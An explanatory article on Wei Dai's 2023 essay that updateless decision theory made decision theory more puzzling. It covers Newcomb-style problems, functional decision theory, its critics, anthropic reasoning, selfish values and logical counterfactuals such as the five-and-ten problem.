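# Wei Dai's "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever"

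## Updateless decision theory and why it looked like an advance, 2009 to 2017

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Its central rule is that an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even if a later observation makes the plan look bad. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, presented a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT), as an advance on the theories that philosophers use. Dai grew less confident, and in September 2023 he posted a short essay, "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever", in which he argued that UDT had exposed seven hard problems and that nobody should have presented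 it as a clear advance.

Decision theorists mostly agree that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the option with the largest sum. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. The two rules give the same answer in everyday choices, but they can differ when something in the world is correlated with the agent's choice without being caused by it.

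### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and otherwise left it empty. The agent chooses after she has gone, and may take both boxes or only box B.

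An EDT agent takes only box B. Given that it takes only B, B is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, B is 99% likely to be empty, and the expected value is $11,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is in B. If p is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. But the predictor will usually have predicted this and left B empty, so the CDT agent usually gets $1,000.

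A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies has the same structure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives 3 each and mutual defection gives 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players are deterministic and know that they are identical. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a CDT agent treats its copy's move as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, so the agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent compares 3 for matching cooperation with 1 for matching defection, and cooperates. It would still cooperate if the other player matched its move only 90% of the time, because its expected payoff would be 2.7 conditional on cooperating and 1.4 conditional on defecting. Many decision theorists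 nonetheless hold that defecting is the rational choice, even against a perfect copy.

EDT also has a well-known weakness. Soares and Fallenstein devised a blackmail case to show it, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell the case with termites. A homeowner has heard a rumor of an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying has no influence on the termites, and it lets anyone who can write such letters take the agent's money. A CDT agent doesn't pay.

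### Counterfactual mugging

Critics think both theories fail in a case from *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. Omega, an honest being who predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $100. On tails, Omega gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. (In Nesov's version, Omega asks for the money on tails, and the prize is $10,000.) Omega now appears, tells you all this, and says that the coin landed heads.

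Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, and a commitment to refuse is worth nothing, so anyone offered the commitment to pay should take it. Once an agent has seen the coin land heads, it can no longer get the $1,000 and paying only costs it $100, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, because the agent would pay to bind its later self to an act that the later self will reject. The timing of the offer matters for CDT in particular. If Omega has already scanned the agent to predict it, a CDT agent refuses even before it learns how the coin fell, because its decision can no longer affect the scan. The article adds that an agent may pay under either theory if it takes seriously the possibility that it is Omega's simulation.

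A CDT agent could rewrite itself to keep the commitments it wishes it had made, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that this would only partly fix the problem. In their "retro blackmail" case, a researcher has stolen a copy of the agent's original source code and can release a virus that costs each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay, so an agent certain to refuse would never face the demand. Yet a CDT agent given the chance to make itself refuse, after the theft but before the attack, would not do so. The researcher's prediction is based on the old code, which the agent's present choice cannot affect, so the agent sees no benefit in changing. CDT agents therefore fix their behavior only for predictions that lie entirely in their future.

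### Dai's definition and the correction of 2010

Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) because Yudkowsky had been slow to publish his own theory and the forum needed something definite to discuss. He framed the question from the point of view of a program. The agent's decision algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y.

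1. S starts with a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each is a candidate for the universe, described as a computation, and some of them run S as a subroutine.
2. S has a prior, a set of probabilities over these programs that takes no observation into account, and a utility function over the ways in which the programs might run.
3. For each possible output Y, S estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Dai assigned this work to a "mathematical intuition" module and did not say how it operates.
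4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule as a formula. The value of Y is the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all E, where E is a combined run of all the programs and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that mathematical intuition assigns to E if S returns Y on X.

The agent never discards worlds that its observations have ruled out. Dai's worked example was counterfactual mugging. In the heads program, S receives "heads" and either hands over the money or keeps it. In the tails program, S never receives "heads", but the program contains Omega's prediction of what S would do on that input, so the output on "heads" affects both programs. At the stakes above, an agent that starts with $100 and pays on "heads" ends with $0 in the heads program and $1,100 in the tails program, an average of $550. If it refuses,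 it ends with $100 in both. The agent therefore pays, gaining an average of $450 over refusing. Even if Omega is fallible, paying is better at these stakes as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than ten percentage points.

An updateless agent still learns from experience in the ordinary sense, since its output can differ for each input. Dai showed this with an urn of five red and five white balls, where the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red and scores points for accuracy. The best rule, judged before any draw, is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 for the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Updateless and updating agents differ only when an output in one situation has consequences in another.

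Dai named two open problems in the post. The first was how to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, for which he treated expected utility as a placeholder. The second was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

In February 2010 Dai posted a counterexample that exposed another flaw. He had assumed that if S chose the best output for each input, the result would be the best overall plan. In the counterexample, one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives 2, and each must say A or B. An experimenter pays them only if their answers differ. The best answer to "1" depends on the answer to "2", but the copy that sees 1 has no information about that answer. The copy that sees 2 has the same problem. If both break the tie in the same way, such as by alphabetical order, both say A and neither is paid.

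UDT 1.1, the corrected version, has the agent choose a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible policies here win. Each copy evaluates all four before it looks at its number, so both run the same calculation, break the tie the same way and choose the same policy, for instance "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks at its number and gives the output that the policy assigns to it. In McAllister's notation, the agent picks the mapping f that maximizes the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) and returns f(X).

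The defect in the original version, UDT 1.0, was not limited to ties. The LessWrong article describes an agent that sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects it would have chosen $10 in the other case does best to choose $10 in this one too. A UDT 1.1 agent compares always choosing $10 with always choosing $20, and takes the $20.

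### One rule for many puzzles

UDT was appealing largely because a single rule handled many old problems. A UDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's reasoning depends on the same algorithm as its own. It also cooperates with its copy, pays Omega, and refuses the retro-blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein credited the theory with two insights, choosing policies and treating a decision as the output of an algorithm that may be running in several places, and their blackmail case shows that an agent needs both. They also pointed to forerunners, including the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued in 1994 for choosing by overall policy. A UDT agent would not want to rewrite itself in any of these cases, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act.

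Dai had come to the subject by a different route, anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe when your own existence or position is part of the evidence. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree over whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post of November 2010, summed up Dai's approach as "You're all your copies at once," meaning that you act as if there were no fact about which day it is.

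Her decision then depends only on the coin's odds and how the payoffs add up, not on the disputed probability. Suppose that at each waking she can accept a bet that loses $4 on heads and wins $3 on tails. On tails she wins twice, so a policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$4) + 0.5 × $6 = $1, and she accepts. If the experimenters honor only one bet per experiment, the same policy is worth −$0.50 and she declines.

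### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), was already known in outline. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarized it as choosing as though you control the logical output of an abstract computation. A TDT agent takes one box and cooperates with its copy. But it updates on what it sees, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

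FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares presented it to philosophers in 2017, keeps the idea of controlling a computation and drops the updating. They compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator causes the other to display 7336, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stays the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between an agent and a good predictor, but not between an agent and the termites in her house.

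The formal version borrows a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a graph. To find out what an act would bring about, one sets a variable by hand, written do(variable = value), and recomputes everything downstream of it while leaving the rest alone. A CDT agent does this to the variable for its physical act. An FDT agent does it to a variable for the output of its own decision function, in a graph whose arrows also show what depends on that output logically:

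FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G the graph, x the observation and V the utility. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is downstream of the function's output, so the agent calculates the same expected values as an EDT agent: $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. In the termite letter problem, the infestation is not downstream of the output, so the agent refuses to pay.

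When an FDT agent sees something new, it switches to a different variable, the output of its function on that input, rather than conditioning on the observation. Take Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 upon seeing B full. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes if they saw B full, so they almost never see it full. The FDT agent considers what follows if its function returns "one box" on the input "full". The predictor probably foresees that and fills the box, for an expected value of about $990,000. If the function returns "two boxes", the box is probably empty and the expected value is about $11,000. So the agent leaves the $1,000, and the same reasoning leads it to pay Omega.

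FDT still differs from UDT in two ways. The first is how the agent supposes that its algorithm returns a given output. In FDT, the agent intervenes on a graph. According to a remark by Soares quoted in the LessWrong article, Dai still wanted to use ordinary conditioning on a distribution that is uncertain about logical facts. This makes UDT's method closer to EDT's, but UDT need not share EDT's problem with the termite letter. If an agent chooses its policy before any letter arrives, the policy is no evidence about termites, and a policy of paying only loses money.

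The second difference is that the published formula selects acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies, but set it aside because the distinction matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. The two numbered copies face such a dilemma, so the 2017 formula, read literally, has the fault that Dai fixed seven years earlier.

In the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the dilemma at hand. They had been unable to construct an intuitively fair case in which FDT loses, and they called the theory "an important advance" over both rivals. Dai later said that the institute had mispositioned it. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledged that they had no method for inferring the graph of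 logical dependence from observation, which they described as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They acknowledged, too, that they could not define fairness formally or say what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

### Schwarz's objections and the replies

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published much of his journal referee report on the paper. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He criticized its scholarship, including its failure to discuss Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. One technical complaint was that he knew of no good model for supposing that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output. His main objections were to FDT's verdicts and to the claim that FDT agents do better.

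Suppose that a blackmailer can ruin you and wants a single payment of $1, and that you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, and Schwarz answers that this is irrelevant to someone who is being blackmailed. But the agent refuses only if the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent weigh the certain cost of being a payer against the chance that the blackmailer targets a refuser by mistake. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if such mistakes happen less than once in a million times. At any higher rate it pays, as Schwarz would. Schwarz can stipulate a rate that low, though, and then he and the FDT agent disagree. He conceded that neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises.

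He observed that which theory performs better depends on which cases one counts. Among agents who actually face the blackmailer's demand, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents look better only if one also counts the demands they never receive. Even then, he argued, an engineer could get similar benefits by giving a CDT agent different preferences. A proud agent would refuse blackmail, and one that cared about its copy's payoff as much as its own would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the copy did, since cooperating yields a joint payoff of 6 rather than 5 if the copy cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if it defects.

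Defenders replied in the comments and on LessWrong. One argued in January 2019 that the situations in which FDT agents lose are logically impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rarer than the situations in which they gain if it is merely good. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought it fairer to compare choices across decision problems regardless of how those problems arose. Another defender held that a person facing a blackmailer cannot assume that she is real, because she may be the hypothetical version whose response the blackmailer is working out. Schwarz said that he was sure he was real, and saw no argument that the point was relevant. One camp evaluates acts in a given situation and the other evaluates policies across all situations, which is the standard an updateless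 theory starts from.

Schwarz's most original case depends less clearly on that choice. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He values existing, even miserably, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", he would probably never have been born, so as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father also exists, but has no children and is happier. The January 2019 commenter replied that the story requires an endless line of ancestors who all made the same choice. That objection works against a strict version in which every generation follows FDT, but Schwarz had claimed only a significant probability that the man's father did. Yudkowsky and Soares could exclude the case as unfair, because the outcome depends on what someone else did. Schwarz had anticipated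 this too, replying that a causal decision theorist can say the same of Newcomb's problem, where the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect.

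## The essay of September 2023, two problems about the self, and the reception

Schwarz rejected FDT's verdicts in particular cases. Dai's complaint was about how many questions the theory left open. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), he wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had perhaps "mispositioned" FDT, which he regards as its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had said that this line of thinking makes decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realized. Before UDT the field had one major open problem, the choice between CDT and EDT that Newcomb's problem brings out. Now it had "a whole bunch more". Dai listed seven:

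1. Indexical values, which refer to oneself, here or now, are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would choose to replace them; UDT assumes that agents have none, but humans seem to.
2. Commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before the others do, extend to the order in which agents work out logical facts, and nobody knows how to make the obvious remedy work, which is to choose by the probabilities one had before working those facts out.
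3. UDT turns rival views of anthropic probability into different preferences, which may only sidestep the problem, and it is unclear where those preferences come from.
4. If a population consists mostly of UDT agents with a few unidentified CDT agents, and they meet in random pairs for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the CDT agents do better.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
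6. UDT agents can treat the correlation between their own decisions and other agents' as a mathematical problem because they have their own source code, but humans have no such access.
7. Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if one's own algorithm returned a given output, or whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

These were the major problems that Dai had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven, and most were "wide open". He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. When the researcher Vanessa Kosoy summarized the essay as suggesting that UDT might have been a wrong turn entirely, he replied "basically yes", though he said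 this was a bit stronger than he would put it.

### Selfish values

Suppose that someone is about to copy you, and that one of the two resulting people will then choose between keeping $1 and giving the other $10. If you think you are equally likely to end up as either person, a rule of keeping the dollar is worth $0.50 to you and a rule of giving is worth $5. You would gladly bind the chooser to give. After the copying, the chooser knows which person she is. The $10 would go to somebody else, so if she is selfish she keeps the dollar. A selfish agent that foresees the copying therefore has a reason to turn itself into some other kind of agent. (This case comes from a comment under an older post by Dai, where the choice is between one unit of pleasure and two.)

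In that post, *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011), he described three ways to design a selfish agent. The first defines the agent's utility by what it perceives, as with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the reward signal it receives. The second defines utility by the state of the world and builds a detailed, permanent description of the agent into the utility function. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

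Dai argued that the first and third designs are not reflectively consistent, because both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent of the third kind that has seen heads, for example, no longer cares about the version of itself that would see tails and collect the prize. The second design is consistent, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Dai thought humans might be agents of the first or third kind, or might once have been and have since changed themselves into the second kind.

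A machine of the third kind would freeze its current values, since that is the best way to satisfy them. A person might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and try to restore her earlier ones. But if she restores the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. She might also keep her inconsistent way of deciding, because she values having a decision theory that isn't too alien. Dai didn't choose among these options, and concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

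In UDT the conflict between the copies can't arise, because both copies rank outcomes by applying the same utility function to the same input. In the formula given earlier, U assigns a number to E, a complete run of all the world programs. A designer could write a function that counts only the money in the left-hand room, but then the copy in the right-hand room would also want the money to go left. No function of E alone can express a preference for "whichever of these people I am". Dai has said that he assumed implicitly, and not entirely on purpose, that utility depends only on E, and that it is unclear how to drop this assumption while keeping the advantages of updatelessness.

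One reader of the 2023 essay asked whether impartial values are just as inconsistent in an agent that updates, and they are. If all the money in counterfactual mugging belongs to a charity, and the agent cares about nothing else, it would commit to paying before the toss but refuse once it has updated on heads. UDT removes this inconsistency because the agent can evaluate both branches with one set of values. A selfish agent that has been copied has no single set of values to go back to unless it gives up its selfishness.

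One of several repairs readers suggested was that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should serve the original's interests. This works in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulating the agent, because an agent that may be the simulation can earn the original the prize by agreeing to pay. When another commenter doubted that "the original" is always well defined, the first reader proposed falling back on whomever the original would have named as its successor. But the repair does not help when Omega predicts without simulating anyone, or when the copies already know which is which.

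A commenter on the 2011 post disputed the claim that humans can't have the second design, arguing that a brain can hold a pointer to its owner instead of a description, much as a number stored in a computer's memory can refer to a location on that same machine. That may well explain how a person can have a stable selfish value, but it doesn't settle the copying case, since the copied pointer refers to a different person in each body. Kosoy compared the disagreement between copies to a person's disagreement with her future self over when to do something. She regarded both as failures of rationality that a rational agent would resolve by internal negotiation. If she is right, the answer to Dai's problem is that people should give up part of what they appear to value.

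### Anthropic probabilities as preferences

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how a dispute about probabilities can turn into one about preferences. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it?

If her policy is to buy at price c, she loses c on heads and gains 1 − c at each of two awakenings on tails. If she adds up her winnings over awakenings, the policy is worth 0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 2(1 − c), which is positive when c is below 2/3. If she averages them, it is worth 0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × (1 − c), which is positive when c is below 1/2. She therefore bets as if the probability of tails were 2/3 when she adds and 1/2 when she averages, and these are the two answers that philosophers dispute. On the updateless view, they have been arguing about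 preferences, since she assigns the coin the same odds in both cases.

The puzzle looks easy with a single bank account, because adding the winnings is the obvious choice. It gets harder if tails produces two separate people, each of whom spends her own winnings. Whether two people with a dollar each is twice as good as one person with a dollar, or only equally good, is an ethical question. Dai had written years before that "Updateless Decision Theory converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems", and in the comments on his 2023 essay he added that humanity doesn't have a great record of solving ethical problems. If either woman cares only about herself, UDT's utility function also can't express that preference.

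Some of Dai's readers had long resisted this conclusion. One argued that anthropic questions must have factual answers, because a person who goes through many rounds of copying will observe some frequency of results. Dai replied with a counterexample. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a man labeled A, labels them B and C, and asks all three to guess, without seeing their labels, whether they are A. He then tells them their labels, copies each of them again, and gives cake to the new copy of anyone who guessed right. At the end of the round he deletes everyone but the original A. The survivor remembers being A every time, yet a policy of guessing "not A" earns two cakes per round and a policy of guessing "A" earns one. The reader objected that killing observers to change the frequency is cheating, and that among everyone who learns a label, only a third learn that they are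 A. Dai's case shows that a remembered frequency can mislead, but not that there is no correct probability.

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), a LessWrong post that tries to turn FDT into a usable procedure, gives a different reason for leaving probabilities out of the problem. Many people who answer 2/3 use the self-indication assumption, which favors a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in one's position that it implies. Tails implies two awakenings, so on waking, Beauty raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. If she follows EDT, she also reasons that her choice determines what happens at both awakenings, so she counts both payoffs. The ticket is then worth (1/3) × (−c) + (2/3) × 2(1 − c), and she buys at any price below 4/5.

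She is now willing to bet at odds of 4 to 1, because she has counted the second awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. She therefore buys at $0.75 and loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. The post's tentative analysis is that FDT has the same fault by default, since it too credits one decision with what several agents do. A CDT agent can update safely because it counts only the payoff at the present awakening, and the most it will pay is 2/3 of a dollar.

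CDT also has trouble with copies. In another case from the post, someone runs three identical simulations of an agent that cannot randomize. Each can press a button at a cost of $1 to the agent, who receives $1,000 if at least two press. If all three press, the agent gains $997. A CDT agent takes the choices of the other two as fixed and knows that those two act alike, so its own press can't raise the total from one to two, and it doesn't press.

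The post proposes that an FDT or EDT agent never update on observations, which is already UDT's rule. It calls this "very unfortunate", partly because the agent must still update on some logical arguments. The agent therefore has to treat working out a sum in its head differently from reading the answer off a calculator, a distinction that looks arbitrary. One commenter saw no difficulty and thought anthropic probabilities were a lossy abstraction anyway.

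The point about double counting supports one part of the updateless view, but it gives no reason to add the payoffs instead of averaging them. The extra awakening can be counted in the probability or in the payoff, and an agent that makes one choice for both awakenings has to leave it out of the probability. When a reader asked why the preference view might be wrong, Dai said he knew of no good argument against it. But he wouldn't call the problem solved until someone showed either which preferences are right or that there is no fact about which are right.

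### Reasoning without one's source code

A UDT agent can reason mathematically about what another program does if its own program returns a certain output. People can't do this, and it is unclear what they should do instead.

One commenter replied that people already reason about how their decisions are linked to those of others. They urge each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did, and not to litter because everyone would live among trash heaps if everyone did. Someone who argues this way picks out the people who are likely to reason as she does, imagines what would happen if they all reached each possible conclusion, and adopts the one with the best outcome. On this view, a copy of the source code is only one kind of evidence about how closely two decisions are linked, and shared origins are another.

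The reply shows that people can reason in this style, but they also need to know how strong the link is. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, if the other player matches your move with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is therefore better only when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. A person facing a stranger has no method for telling whether q is 60% or 80%. UDT 1.1 also requires a fixed order for searching through the policies, which is even more exact, and a commenter in a later LessWrong discussion gave this as a reason to doubt that humans can run it.

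### How readers received the essay

Dai qualified his criticism almost immediately, saying in a comment that it was probably unfair to MIRI, because the institute had sent him drafts of its paper and he didn't think he had objected to the positioning. He wrote that UDT had looked more like a clear advance in the early days, because it seemed to solve several old problems at once and nobody yet knew that the open ones would stay open for so long. Some of the open problems were already familiar. A comment under *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives a "handy list" of open problems in decision theory, starting with the case of the lone CDT agent.

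The essay was popular by LessWrong's standards, scoring 230 points. A moderator curated it, which is how the site recommends posts, and praised its list of open problems and the discussion among longtime contributors. One reader disagreed with the main claim but still called UDT a clear advance. This reader wrote that UDT opens many puzzles, but that the intuition behind it is more satisfying than CDT or EDT even if a full formal version is hard to find. That view is compatible with most of Dai's list, and he and the reader differ mainly over how much an intuition is worth without a working theory. In a later review comment, another reader said the essay had made little impression at first. After working on particular problems, mostly about trade between agents who can only predict or simulate one another, this reader had come to think its thesis was true and important, though perhaps not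 every example had aged well.

Dai hasn't withdrawn the list. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, an index of problems he had tried to make visible to other people, mainly because they bear on AI risk. He lists decision theory among the philosophical problems, and his own theory, UDT, with utilitarianism under specific ideas that have problems.

### Hidden metaphysics, or a theory of commitment

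In 2026 another LessWrong post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, quoted Dai's complaint about positioning but diagnosed the problem with FDT's presentation differently. Its example is another blackmailer who makes a threat only after predicting that you will pay. Everyone agrees that you should make yourself a person who refuses, if you get the chance beforehand. But why should you refuse if the threat has already arrived and you had never considered the question?

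The post describes three ways to make sense of refusing. There may be other branches of reality, in which your refusal prevents the threat. Your refusal may somehow make the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or you may be an abstract computation, which determines both what the predictor foresees and what your body does. The writer is sympathetic to all three, but points out that they are metaphysical claims that most people don't accept. The writer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares confused readers, including their referees, by saying that FDT needs no such commitments.

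A commenter answered that a person can refuse without any unusual beliefs about reality, by judging an act good when it belongs to the strategy that wins most. The writer asked in what sense refusing wins for an AI blackmailed just after its creation, since refusing leads to worse outcomes for that AI. This is the problem of indexical values again. An agent that cares about itself, here and now, has no reason to refuse, while one that cares equally about all the situations its policy affects does. In the post, the writer considers the option of caring about other branches without claiming that they exist, but dismisses it as a formal trick, arguing that nobody cares about things that don't seem real at a gut level. The post offers little evidence for this claim about human psychology.

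The same writer has worked out a less metaphysical version, called commitment theory. A commitment theorist commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, without claiming that the resulting acts are rational when the time comes. The writer tests the theory on a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left you two boxes, and you must take one. The right box will cover your home in glitter, which will take you hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb only if she predicted that you would take the right box on seeing the bomb, and you can see a bomb there. Under FDT, you should take the left box and die. Judged in advance, that policy replaces certain hours of cleaning with a tiny chance of death, so you might well have committed to it. A commitment theorist who takes the left box is loyal to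 her past self, and can agree with FDT's critics that she would be better off breaking her word.

Commitment theory gives people nearly everything FDT does, because almost no one was predicting them closely before they committed. It doesn't cover the newly created AI, which has had no time to commit. The writer doesn't think the theory ultimately succeeds and prefers to argue openly for the metaphysics.

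Dai replied that his 2009 post had been explicit about its metaphysics. He had proposed, as the default, the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. He had also allowed for the possibility that people have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not those structures exist physically, an option the 2026 post dismisses. He agreed that FDT's presentation had played this down.

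Dai also knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT, and thought that FDT's greater prominence was "more sociopolitical than based on the merits". FDT had an academic paper and Yudkowsky's support, and the attention these brought led to more attention. Dai hadn't objected because he expected progress to be fast enough that it wouldn't matter which version was published first. Now that progress had largely stalled, he thought the imbalance was harmful, since outsiders judge the whole community's competence by FDT. He also saw a deeper problem with the metaphysics. Someone who believes that all possible worlds exist has a reason not to discard the ones she doesn't observe, but a world in which a digit of pi has the wrong value isn't possible, and it seems to make no sense to say that it exists.

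## Reasoning about logical facts and how updateless to be, up to 2026

Impossible worlds arise in ordinary decisions as well as in puzzles about pi. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so when an agent that knows its own program asks "what if I did otherwise?", it is imagining something that cannot happen. UDT and FDT agents choose by comparing the candidate outputs of their own algorithm, all but one of which are mathematically impossible.

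### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take and keep either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the payoff rule. To decide, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x" and "if I take the $10, I get y". As soon as it has proved one statement of each form, it takes the bill with the higher proven payoff.

In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the agent proves "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. Since it never takes the $10, the second statement is vacuously true. The agent gets $5 less than it could have, even though it made no logical error.

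The agent can verify that if it proves the odd statement and acts on it, it will take the $5, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a standard result in logic, a sufficiently strong system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of the odd statement exists, and the agent takes the $5 if it finds this proof before the sensible one.

There are two ways to make "what if" precise, and Dai's seventh problem covers both. With a logical conditional, the agent treats the supposition as information and asks what is true, or probable, given that its algorithm returns a certain output. This fails when the agent is sure it won't return that output, because in logic anything follows from a falsehood, and in probability theory the agent would have to divide by zero.

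With a logical counterfactual, the agent imagines changing its output and works out what else would change, as in FDT. It can do this even when it is certain of its output, but it needs a rule for what to hold fixed. For example, the rules of arithmetic don't determine whether 6289 + 1048 would be 7338 if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing a mathematical falsehood, and saw no obvious reason to treat a different output as one. Dai also asked whether either definition leads to reasonable decisions. The five-and-ten problem shows why a precise definition isn't enough, since the agent decided badly even though every conditional it proved was true.

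### Actions that the agent never takes

Perhaps the agent should rely on probabilities instead of proofs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. It works like a betting market in which simple programs called traders bet on claims. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders who keep betting badly run out of money. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 10%.

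*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 post, shows that the five-and-ten problem comes back in this setting. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get less than $5 if it takes the $10. The bet is conditional, so it is void if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent consults the prices and takes the $5, so the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet in the next round. The market corrects bad beliefs only when someone loses money on them, and nobody loses money on conditional bets about an action the agent never takes.

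A commenter pointed out that agents using proofs can already solve this example. Another agreed but said the example represents harder decisions, in which the agent can't prove what each action yields and has to generalize from experience.

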